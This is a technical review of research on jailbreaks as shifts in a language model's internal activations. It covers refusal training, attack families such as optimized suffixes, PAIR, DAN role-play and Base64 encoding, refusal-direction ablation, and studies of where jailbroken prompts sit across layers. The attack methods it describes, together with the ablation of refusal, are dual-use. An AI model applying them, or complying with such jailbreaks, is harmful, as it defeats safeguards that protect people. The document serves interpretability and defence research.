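# Jailbreaks as latent shifts that make harmful requests look harmless

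## Refusal training, jailbreaks and reading a model's activations

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that makes a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give a mild example in *Jailbroken*. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused to tell them what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign, but it answered when they added an instruction to begin the reply with an eager phrase of agreement.

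Several research groups have since studied how such changes affect open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. They find that a successful jailbreak tends to move the model's internal representation of a harmful request towards its representations of harmless requests. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) reports this pattern, with gemma-7b as a partial exception. In the stop sign example, the representation of the wrapped question would move closer to that of a question about pruning a hedge.

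### How a model learns to refuse

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of training and examines the last. Pre-training on a very large body of text teaches the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Instruction fine-tuning then trains it to do whatever a prompt asks. Finally, safety fine-tuning uses examples in which the preferred reply to a harmful request is a refusal.

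In supervised refusal training, the developer pairs each prompt x with a preferred reply y⁺, which is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a helpful answer if it is harmless. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the cross-entropy loss ℓ(y⁺) small on average. This loss is small when the model gives y⁺ a high probability.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds a second model, trained on people's choices between replies, and rewards the chat model for replies that this second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization does without the second model. It takes pairs of replies, with y⁺ preferred to y⁻, and maximises the average of

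log σ( β[ℓ₀(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁺)] − γ[ℓ₀(y⁻) − ℓ(y⁻)] )

Here ℓ₀ is the loss under the model before safety training, ℓ is the loss under the model being trained, β and γ are positive weights, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression grows as the refusal becomes more probable, and the harmful answer less probable, than before safety training.

None of these objectives defines harm, so the model has to learn to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones from the example prompts and replies. Single words are not enough to tell them apart. Jain and colleagues point out that "design a bomb" calls for a refusal, while "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" do not. The safety examples are also far fewer and less varied than the pre-training text, and mostly in English.

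### Kinds of jailbreak

Six families of attack recur in this literature:

- Optimized suffixes: GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the model's own gradients to find a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes compliance likely when it follows the request.
- Genetic search: AutoDAN breeds variants of a prompt and keeps those that make a harmful reply more probable.
- Rewriting by another model: in PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) an attacker model queries the target and revises its prompt until one version works.
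- Persuasion: the attacker rephrases the request with techniques that people use to talk each other into things.
- Role-play templates: the attacker drops the request into a hand-written frame, such as the widely shared one that has the model play a character called DAN.
- Encodings and other languages: the attacker writes the request in a cipher, in Base64 (a scheme for writing bytes as ordinary characters) or in a language that safety training covered poorly.

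GCG needs access to the model's parameters, but anyone with a chat window can use the hand-written methods. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, ran GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and hand-written templates against the same three models. Most comparisons of this sort report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak obtains a harmful answer.

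### Two explanations from 2023

Why should such different tricks all work? Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons, both of which lie in how developers train the models.

Wei and colleagues called the first "competing objectives". A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can make the first two conflict with the third. On this account, telling the model to begin with a phrase of agreement works in two steps. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions, so the model produces the phrase. Refusals almost never follow such a phrase in pre-training text, so the most probable continuation is then an answer. To check that the wording mattered, Wei and colleagues changed the required opening to "Hello!", and GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful material.

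The other explanation is mismatched generalization, in which safety training fails to extend to inputs the model can otherwise handle. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in English but answered it when it was written in Base64. Large models learn Base64 from pre-training text, but safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that encoding. A coverage gap is a kind of input, such as Base64, that safety training did not include and to which refusal did not generalize.

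Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts that Wei and colleagues evaluated, including all 32 in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own adversarial testing, which the companies had used to inform safety training. The models date from spring 2023, so the figures don't describe those sold today, but the two explanations have lasted. Both are based only on the models' behaviour. Wei and colleagues could not see the training data or internals of GPT-4 and Claude, so they had to infer what safety training had left out from which attacks succeeded. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a prominent hypothesis and said the specific reasons for failure were insufficiently understood.

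### Activations and where to read them

Researchers can inspect the internal computations of open-weight models. A model splits a prompt into tokens and computes a vector for each token at each layer. This vector is called an activation, hidden state or representation. It has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

Each layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. If x is a token's activation at the start of a layer, then, leaving out some details,

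x̃ = x + Attn(x and the activations of all earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms one token's vector at a time. Each layer adds these outputs to the token's vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream for later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

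Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only activations near the end of a prompt can reflect the whole request. A chat model receives the user's text inside a chat template, a fixed frame of special tokens that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The two positions that matter most are the last instruction token, which is the final token of the user's text, and the last prompt token, which is the final token before the model starts to answer, including the template's closing tokens.

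In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three models plain harmful requests after deleting the few closing tokens that normally follow the user's text. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 58.9%, while the rates for Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B fell from nearly 100% to between 81% and 86%. Some of what produces a refusal therefore seems to form only after the user's text ends. Zhao and colleagues argue that the models encode harmfulness at the end of the user's text and refusal at the end of the closing tokens.

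### The measuring tools, in two dimensions

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Two plain harmful prompts give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two plain harmless prompts give (0, 4) and (2, 6). These are anchor prompts, used to locate the two clusters. The harmful cluster is centred at (5, 2) and the harmless cluster at (1, 5).

Subtracting the harmless centre from the harmful one gives the difference in means, r = (4, −3). Its length is 5, so the unit vector is r̂ = (0.8, −0.6). The opposite direction, from the harmful centre to the harmless one, is the acceptance direction. The projection of an activation x onto r̂ is the number r̂·x, calculated by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

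| Point | Coordinates | Projection onto r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the harmful anchors | (5, 2) | 2.8 |
| Centre of the harmless anchors | (1, 5) | −2.2 |
| A harmful request, plain | (5, 1) | 3.4 |
| The same request with a jailbreak | (2, 5) | −1.4 |

The jailbreak has moved the request by (−3, 4). This difference between the activation with the jailbreak and without it is the latent shift. It has length 5 and covers 4.8 units along the acceptance direction. Cosine similarity takes the lengths out:

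cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. Here the cosine between the shift and the acceptance direction is 4.8/5, or 0.96. A shift of (3, 4) would be just as long but have a cosine of 0, so it would move the request no closer to the harmless side.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without using the labels. It centres the points on their mean, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. For the four anchors, the first component is about (0.84, −0.55) and accounts for 76% of the variance. It is almost parallel to r̂ because these points differ mainly in harmfulness. If the prompts had differed more in length or topic, the first component would have reflected that difference instead.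 *Jailbreak Antidote* (2024) uses the first component of a mixture of benign and harmful prompts as its safety direction, which assumes that the prompts differ mainly in harmfulness. PCA also produces the two-dimensional plots common in this field, which omit any variation outside the two directions they keep.

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training sets the weights and threshold from labelled activations. A probe with r̂ as its weights and a threshold of 0.3, halfway between the two centres, classifies all four anchors correctly. It also classifies the plain request as harmful and the jailbroken one as harmless. *JailbreakLens* (2024) trains probes on real models' activations for plain harmful and safe prompts, then applies them to jailbreak prompts. A successful probe shows that the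 information is present in the activation, but not whether the model uses it.

Steering gets at that second matter by changing activations while the model runs. Adding r to the harmless centre puts it exactly on the harmful centre. Directional ablation instead removes whatever lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

In the example ablation sends both centres to the same point, (2.76, 3.68), so later layers can no longer tell the centres apart.

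Activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are almost at right angles, so even a modest cosine can look meaningful. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the cosines expected by chance in OLMo-3-7B. If activations filled the space evenly, unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.012. But at the control token where the template ends and the answer begins, activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and the 95th percentile of chance cosines is 0.41. A cosine of 0.3 measured at the end of a prompt may therefore be due to chance, so researchers who report one need to give the chance baseline too.

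### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the best-known use of these tools in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at each layer and each closing token of the chat template. They then tested the resulting vectors on separate validation prompts and kept the one that best stopped refusals when ablated and best caused them when added, with little other change in behaviour. They called this vector the refusal direction.

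Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating the direction at every layer and token lowered refusal rates, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the vector at a single layer raised refusal rates on 100 harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also studied how one jailbreak changes a model's activations. They appended an adversarial suffix to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B and, for comparison, random suffixes of the same length. The cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction stayed high with the random suffixes but dropped to roughly the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial one. In the eight attention heads (separate units of the attention step) that contribute most to the refusal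 direction, attention also shifted from the instruction to the adversarial suffix. These results could explain how a string of gibberish hides a harmful request, but they cover only one suffix on one small model.

Arditi and colleagues caution that their result is an existence proof, because their procedure uses several heuristics to search for whichever vector works. They also leave open what the direction means. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of adding or removing the vector, but the vector could equally represent harm or danger.

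In later work, one direction is still enough to turn safety refusals on and off in several small open models, though other directions can do the same and other kinds of refusal need more than one. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly, by steering Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with one, two, three and five directions. The first direction produced nearly all of the effect on refusals of harmful requests, but even five directions did not reliably control refusals in general, such as those a model gives when it is instructed to turn down every request.

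A single direction is enough to control refusal, but other directions can control it too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. Each direction in a cone is a mix of up to five basis vectors in non-negative amounts. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more mutually independent directions together suppressed refusal more effectively than ablating the single difference in means, so whether one direction is enough is partly a matter of degree.

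Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, derived a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of these directions pushed models towards refusing every request, including harmless ones. Removing the safety direction was more selective, as the models still refused 30 to 50% of the requests they had previously refused for reasons such as missing information or lack of ability.

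Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B does write out its reasoning, and Reblitz-Richardson found that this text can push the model toward either refusing or complying. Activations read at the end of the prompt may therefore be a weaker predictor of whether such models refuse.

The reason refusal occupies so few dimensions is less clear. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces it to the training data in a case study of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2. When the training refusals all begin alike, the gradients and the resulting refusal features concentrate in a few directions. More varied openings can spread both out and make refusal harder to ablate.

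## Measuring how far a jailbreak moves a harmful request

*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* follows much the same steps as the two-dimensional example, but with real models. Lin, He and colleagues located a harmful and a harmless cluster in five open-weight chat models, ran three attacks against each model, and measured how far the attacks moved requests along the line between the clusters. Later studies have used more prompts, more layers and other models, and their results agree with only part of the original findings.

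### From anchor prompts to a distance

The anchors are 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions that resemble each other in format and length. One harmless anchor is about how to capture precious moments on a family trip, and its harmful counterpart is about how to capture a person and hold them captive. This resemblance makes the first principal component more likely to reflect harmfulness.

For each prompt x, Lin and colleagues took h(x), the final-layer activation of the last input token. They fitted PCA to the 200 anchor activations and kept two components, so g(h(x)) is the prompt's position in a plane. From the anchors' positions they calculated

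c_a = the average of g(h(x)) over the harmless anchors

c_r = the average of g(h(x)) over the harmful anchors

e_a = (c_a − c_r) / |c_a − c_r|

The vector e_a is the acceptance direction, scaled to length 1.

They then took the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests that many jailbreak studies use, and attacked each one with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. An attack succeeded if the model gave a helpful, on-topic reply to the harmful request. For a group of prompts with centre c, the distance from the harmful centre is (c − c_r)·e_a, and the remaining distance to the harmless centre is (c_a − c)·e_a.

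In Llama-2-7b, the centre of the plain requests is 5.5 units from the harmful centre and 85.0 from the harmless one, so the two anchor centres are about 90.5 units apart.

| Prompts for Llama-2-7b | Number | Distance from harmful centre | Share of the way to harmless centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 100 | 5.5 | 6% |
| AutoDAN, failed | 89 | 15.5 | 17% |
| GCG, failed | 60 | 17.8 | 20% |
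| AutoDAN, successful | 11 | 44.4 | 49% |
| GCG, successful | 40 | 45.0 | 50% |
| PAIR, failed | 94 | 52.9 | 58% |
| PAIR, successful | 6 | 61.5 | 68% |

Within each attack, the successful prompts lie farther towards the harmless cluster than the failed ones. But even the successful GCG prompts are, on average, only halfway there.

Failed PAIR prompts lie farther along this axis (52.9) than successful GCG prompts (45.0), so no single threshold separates success from failure across attacks. The same reversal appears in all five models. One possible reason is that GCG leaves the request intact and appends a suffix, while PAIR rewrites the whole request. Rewriting may remove some of the harmful content, which would move the request closer to the harmless cluster but also make the jailbreak fail, because the reply would no longer give what the original request asked for. Lin and colleagues don't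 test this. The 61.5 for successful PAIR prompts on Llama-2-7b is also a rough figure, since it comes from only six prompts.

For Llama-2-7b, the plane's two components account for 46.4% and 4.0% of the variance among the anchors. About 86% of the variance in the plane is between the harmful and harmless groups rather than within them, so the difference between the groups accounts for roughly 43% of all the variance among the anchors. That is a lot for a space with thousands of dimensions. But the distances in the table measure only the part of the latent shift that lies along one line.

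### Where the pattern weakens

The pattern is clear mainly in the two Llama 2 models. This table gives the GCG distances from the harmful centre for all five models.

| Model | Distance between anchor centres | Plain requests | GCG, failed | GCG, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 90.5 | 5.5 | 17.8 | 45.0 |
| Llama-2-13b | 59.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3 | 20.9 | 33.6 | 35.9 |
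| Gemma-7b | 79.4 | 7.9 | 38.7 | 41.1 |
| Vicuna-7b | 34.3 | 19.8 | −4.8 (one prompt) | 2.6 |

In Llama-3-8B, successful GCG prompts are only 2.3 units ahead of failed ones, or 3% of the distance between the centres. Both groups have moved well away from the plain requests, but their positions do little to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The gap also depends on when GCG stops. In the main experiment, GCG stopped as soon as it succeeded. When Lin and colleagues let it keep running, the lead of successful over failed prompts in Llama-2-7b shrank from 27.2 units to 13.4.

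Gemma-7b barely separates the anchors. Its two centres are as far apart as those of the Llama models, but the prompts scatter so widely around them that only 8% of the total variance lies between the groups. For PAIR the order reverses, with failed prompts at 45.5 and successful ones at 43.5. Lin and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's lack of explicit safety alignment. That explanation fits poorly with their own success rates, since Gemma gave harmful answers to under 5% of the plain AdvBench requests. It must distinguish harmful requests somehow, and a plot of two components at the final layer may not show how. *NeuroBreak* (2025) avoids this weakness of PCA by training a probe for harmfulness and using the probe's direction as one axis of the plot.

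The figures for Vicuna-7b in the paper's appendix contradict the hypothesis. Vicuna is a Llama model fine-tuned for chat without additional safety training. Plain harmful requests already lie nearer to its harmless centre (14.5) than to its harmful one (19.8), yet it gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of them. Under the hypothesis, successful jailbreaks should move requests toward the harmless centre, but successful prompts from all three attacks lie farther from it than the plain requests do, at 17.2 for PAIR, 18.3 for AutoDAN and 31.7 for GCG, which succeeded on 99 of 100 requests.

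So the pattern is strongest in models with heavy safety training. This may be because such training organises a model's final layer around the choice between refusing and answering. Five models are too few to establish a link between safety training and the pattern, and Gemma's low rate of harmful answers doesn't fit one very well.

### Paraphrasing and transfer between models

If a jailbreak works by moving the request, disrupting the jailbreak should move the request back. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase jailbreak prompts before passing them to Llama-2-7b. GCG's success rate fell from 40% to 1%, and AutoDAN's fell from 11% to 1%.

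Lin and colleagues also measured how far paraphrasing moved prompts in the model's representation, using versions of the two attacks modified to push along the acceptance direction. Paraphrasing cut the successes of modified GCG from 75 to 5. For each group of prompts, they treated "before paraphrasing" and "after" as two classes and calculated the share of variance that lay between them. Among the GCG prompts that stopped working, that share was 54% in the two main components and 12% in all the others. Among the few that still worked, it was 1% in the main components. Lin and colleagues infer that paraphrasing changes how the model represents a prompt's harmfulness but preserves the rest of its meaning.

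Two of their other results weaken the inference. GCG prompts that failed both before and after paraphrasing moved almost as much in the main components (48%), so a large shift there doesn't indicate a change in outcome. The AutoDAN prompts that stopped working hardly moved in the main components (4%) and moved more in the others (13%). Paraphrasing removes GCG's gibberish suffix altogether, which would explain the large shift. AutoDAN prompts are readable text, and paraphrasing seems to defeat them in a way that the main components don't capture.

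Jailbreak prompts transfer poorly between models. Lin and colleagues took the prompts from 100 GCG attacks on Llama-2-7b, 40 of which had worked there, and tried them on other models. None worked on Llama-2-13b or GPT-4, 2 worked on Llama-3-8B, 3 on Gemma-7b and 8 on Vicuna-7b, but 30 worked on GPT-3.5. The AutoDAN prompts also mostly failed, except on Vicuna, where 35 worked, compared with 11 on the original target. Pushing the prompts along Llama-2-7b's acceptance direction didn't reliably help them transfer. Lin and colleagues conjecture that each model represents harmfulness in its own way, so a direction computed in one gives little information about another.

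Results on transfer between requests suggest that the acceptance direction doesn't fully explain how jailbreaks work, even within one model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) ranks suffixes by how many harmful requests each one unlocks. The three least successful suffixes barely reduced the activations' cosine similarity to the refusal direction, while the three most successful reduced it a great deal. Suffixes also worked on more requests if they shifted activations at right angles to the refusal direction, which a measurement along a single line leaves out.

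### Do jailbreaks look harmless early or late?

Lin and colleagues examined only the final layer. Llama-2-7b has 32 layers, and researchers disagree about which layer is the first where a jailbroken request resembles a harmless one.

*EEG-Defender* (Zhao, Dou and Huang, 2024) found that jailbreaks shift towards harmless prompts mostly in the later layers. It compared 60 harmless prompts, 60 plain harmful prompts and 60 jailbreaks in Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, another fine-tuned Llama model. In layers 6 and 8, the jailbreaks were grouped with the harmful prompts. By layer 12 they had shifted slightly towards the harmless ones, and by layers 28 and 32 they were much closer to them. On this account, the early layers still represent what the request is about, and the resemblance to harmless prompts develops as the model gets closer to producing its first word.

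Zhao, Dou and Huang supported this with 5,082 prompts from real users of an online demonstration of Vicuna. Of the 384 harmful prompts, Llama 2 refused 302 and Vicuna refused 140. For each model, they trained a classifier at each layer on the harmless prompts and the refused ones, then applied it to the harmful prompts that the model had failed to refuse. Accuracy exceeded 80% in both models up to the twelfth layer, and the early classifiers did much better than the later ones. They then built a defence that refuses a request when enough of the early classifiers flag it, and reported that it cut attack success rates by roughly 85%.

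He, Wang and colleagues found nearly the reverse in *JailbreakLens*. Their seven attacks included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and several that hide the request in a layered story, a table to fill in or a piece of code to complete. In roughly the first ten layers, their probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. In the last ten layers of Llama-2-7b, the probes still classified the story, table and code attacks as safe, but classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful.

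He and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activation into the words it would make most probable as the start of a reply. In the middle and late layers of Llama-2-7b, plain safe prompts gave words such as "Sure" and plain harmful prompts gave refusals. The story and table attacks gave words like those from the safe prompts. One example GCG prompt gave both kinds of word, with the affirmative ones ahead in the last few layers. One example PAIR prompt gave only refusals, which is somewhat at odds with the Llama-2-7b distances above, where PAIR prompts had moved the farthest.

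Differences in the comparison prompts may partly explain why Zhao, Dou and Huang found that jailbreaks look harmful in early layers and harmless in late ones, while He et al. found that some do the opposite. Zhao, Dou and Huang took their harmless prompts from a general collection of instructions and their harmful ones from AdvBench, so the two groups probably differed in vocabulary and phrasing as well as harm. Early layers stay close to the words themselves, and a jailbreak built around an AdvBench request contains AdvBench words, which could make it look harmful there. He et al. instead had GPT-4 edit each harmful prompt into a safe one on the same topic, such as turning a question about stealing personal information into one about protecting it, so topic words help much less in telling the two groups apart. Their probes also approached 99% accuracy on plain prompts only from about the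 tenth layer, so their results from earlier layers deserve less weight.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) plots Llama-2-7b's representations of 150 prompts of each type at layers 5, 10 and 15. Successful jailbreaks first lie between the harmful and harmless clusters, then converge on the harmful one by layer 10. *EEG-Defender* reports movement in the opposite direction in the same model family.

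The measurement depends on the token as well as the layer. Zhao and colleagues compared several positions around the end of the prompt and found that requests grouped by harmfulness, regardless of whether the model refused, only at the last instruction token. Two studies that use different tokens may therefore be measuring different properties.

### A larger sample

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, argue that these contradictions come from small samples. They assembled 32,507 prompts: 20,000 harmless, 8,556 harmful and 3,951 jailbreaks from seven methods. They also reran earlier comparisons at a larger scale, and the pictures changed:

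- With 100 prompts of each type, as in *JailbreakLens*, harmless and harmful prompts were linearly separable at the first layer and most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side. With 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful prompts, the separation was no longer linear and half the jailbreaks lined up with the harmful prompts.
- With 60 of each type, as in *EEG-Defender*, jailbreaks at layer 27 lay close to the harmless prompts. With 500 of each they lay apart from both groups.
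- With 60 of each type, as in *Jailbreak Antidote*, jailbreaks at layer 14 sat between the two groups. With 500 of each they clustered on the harmful side.

To map the full sample, Gao and colleagues used multidimensional scaling, which arranges points in a plane while preserving the distances between them as closely as possible. In most layers, the harmless and harmful prompts overlapped, and no straight line separated them. The jailbreak prompts lay outside the harmful region, in regions of their own that overlapped little with the other groups. The shift began in the low layers and was strongest in the low and middle ones. Gao and colleagues therefore replace the line between two clusters with a closed boundary around the harmful region. On their account, a jailbreak succeeds by moving out of that region in any direction, even if it doesn't end up among the harmless prompts.

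One test pushed the activations of harmful requests a distance r in a random direction. Without a push, the model refused over 99% of the requests. Refusals declined as r grew, dropping sharply over a narrow range (about 10 to 20 units at the first layer). Deeper layers needed a larger push. If random directions work, stopping refusals doesn't require a special direction, although a random push may need to be much longer than one along the acceptance direction. However, a reply counted as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and a large random push can make a model produce odd text that contains neither such a phrase nor any harmful help. The test would wrongly count that text as a successful jailbreak.

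Gao and colleagues also drew a ball around the harmful centre, large enough to hold 80% of the harmful prompts. For every type of jailbreak, fewer than 40% of the activations fell inside it. They then built a defence that squeezes extreme coordinates back towards their average, which brought every type of jailbreak fully inside the ball. With this defence, their Vicuna model's refusal rate rose from 4% to 100% for GCG, but only from 6% to 44% for AutoDAN. Since more than half of the AutoDAN prompts still got past the model, being inside the ball can't be enough to produce a refusal.

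The sample is large, but the map comes from one model, Vicuna-7B-v1.3. Lin and colleagues found jailbreaks moving the wrong way in the Vicuna family, so the disagreement with the earlier papers may be due as much to the choice of model as to the number of prompts. The larger sample was also more varied, with harmful prompts from several datasets, and variety alone would make the groups harder to separate. A comparable map of a heavily safety-trained model such as Llama 2 would help explain the disagreement.

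Kadali and Papalexakis also found that jailbreaks remain distinguishable from harmless prompts. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), they trained classifiers that could tell the two apart from internal activations in several model families, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. In Mamba, the two were already separable in early layers and became more so in deeper ones. This is consistent with the distances for Llama 2, because a jailbroken request can move towards the harmless side on one axis while differing from every harmless request on many others.

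### How the choice of harmless anchors changes the result

Any distance to a harmless cluster depends on which harmless prompts define the cluster. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice can matter, although they didn't measure distance. They used the logit lens to turn the activation at each token into probabilities for the next token, then calculated the entropy, or how spread out those probabilities are. Their best score counts how often entropy changes from one token to the next in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

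They measure how well the score separates harmful from harmless prompts with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.94 when the harmless prompts came from two collections of ordinary chat requests and safe prompts. When they switched to JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which were written to resemble harmful requests in style, the average fell to 0.35 in both models, and in Gemma-7b it fell from 0.76 to 0.44. These averages are below 0.5, so the harmless prompts now tended to score as more harmful than the harmful ones.

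Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that their score reflects a prompt's structure, not its harmfulness. Their choice of models supports this, since the Llama and Gemma versions are base models without chat or safety training. The 0.94 for Llama is therefore very unlikely to come from refusal training. Their harmful prompts were mostly plain requests, and they did not check whether any prompt obtained a harmful answer. The experiment thus provides little direct evidence about jailbreaks, but it gives a clear reason to be careful with anchors.

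Probes have the same problem. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports probes that detected malicious prompts with 99 to 100% accuracy when the harmless training prompts came from Dolly, a general instruction dataset. Accuracy fell to between 18% and 37% on cleaned versions of four malicious test sets, which controlled for superficial patterns. The probes had mostly learned the phrasing and trigger words common in malicious prompts.

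Differences in length and style between the harmful and harmless anchors could distort a measured latent shift. Suppose the harmful anchors are short, blunt commands and the harmless ones are longer and chattier. The acceptance direction will then point partly towards long, chatty text. Adding a long, chatty role-play template would move any request along that direction, even if the model still treated the request as harmful. *LatentBreak* (2025) raises prompt length as a possible reason why common jailbreaks form tight clusters near the harmless prompts in Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B. Lin and colleagues' study partly guards against this problem by using matched anchors, so the direction itself should depend little on length or format. But the study's jailbreak prompts still differ from the anchors in both.

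A better control is to apply the same jailbreak to harmful and harmless requests. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) does this by rewriting AdvBench requests into harmless counterparts, putting both versions through the same jailbreak procedure and testing whether a linear classifier can still tell them apart at the last prompt token. Both groups then carry the same kind of wrapper, so the wrapper alone can't account for a difference between them. The test also shows whether harm can still be detected with the wrapper in place, which is more useful to know than whether jailbreaks are near harmless prompts. The paper reports that jailbreaks make the two groups harder to tell apart.

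In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer chat model, the layout of jailbreaks also depends on the harmless prompts used for comparison. *TERM* (2026) plots jailbreaks against four sets of harmless prompts: simple instructions, school mathematics problems, general assistant requests and a mixture. Some families of jailbreak formed distinct clusters, while others overlapped with each other or lay close to harmless prompts. No single region contained all the jailbreaks in any of the plots. The plots preserve neighbourhoods but distort larger distances, so they are better evidence against a single jailbreak region than for any particular arrangement.

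### Newer models and reasoning models

Most of the measurements come from models that were two or three years old by 2026.

| Models | Released | Studies of where jailbreaks lie |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Vicuna | 2023 | Lin and colleagues; *JailbreakLens*; Zhao, Dou and Huang; Gao and colleagues (Vicuna only) |
| Gemma 7B | 2024 | Lin and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | Lin and colleagues; *JailbreakLens* |
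| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | *TERM* |

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) has the closest measurement for chat models released in 2025. It tests Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, plus Llama-3.1-8B. It gradually changes the input from the plain harmful request to the jailbreak and records when the attack first succeeds. In the Qwen3 models, many attacks succeeded within the first 5% of the change. In the Gemma 3 and Llama models, they typically succeeded between 20% and 60% of the way. The activations also shifted in a consistent direction as the models went from refusing to answering. These results extend the idea of a latent shift to newer models and suggest that some need a much smaller change than others. Because the measured directions run from refusing to answering, the results do not show that the requests moved toward a harmless cluster.

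*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) finds a graded version of the result. Across operational states, meaning the conditions under which a model is running, the average position of prompts on a refusal-related axis tracks the attack success rate. The relationship also held on some prompts not used to find the axis. The paper claims that position predicts vulnerability, but not that it causes it.

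No published study appears to have repeated the distance measurement on reasoning models with matched anchors and a range of jailbreaks. It is hard to choose where to measure, since the chain of thought that these models write before answering can still change the outcome. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* When they fixed a particular chain, the model's choice between refusing and complying varied much less. In models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could completely determine whether the model refused.

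The refusal signal can also change at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trains a linear probe to predict refusal from the last token's activation and applies it throughout the reasoning. In models that do badly on safety benchmarks, the predicted chance of refusal dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. In Microsoft's Phi and the thinking version of Qwen3, it dropped little or not at all, and sometimes rose. Measuring only at the end of the prompt would have missed this difference. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) links longer reasoning to a weaker refusal signal at the last input token and reports a similar pattern in GPT-OSS-20B.

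A proper test on reasoning models would therefore need at least two readings. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes one just before the reasoning starts and another just before the final answer, for 300 harmless and 300 harmful prompts. It fits a single PCA to both sets of readings, so positions at the two stages are directly comparable. Adding jailbroken versions of the same harmful prompts would show whether the shift is already present when the model starts to reason or develops during the reasoning.

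## Testing whether the shift causes the model to comply

Distances and clusters cannot show that the latent shift makes a model comply. A jailbreak changes many features of a prompt at once, including its length, tone and the kind of reply requested. Any of these changes could make the model comply, and the shift towards the harmless cluster could be a side effect.

At the final layer, causation could run the other way, with a jailbroken request looking harmless because the model is about to answer it. The last token's activation there is used directly to choose the reply's first word, so prompts about to get a reply beginning "Sure" will tend to have similar activations, whatever led the model to comply.

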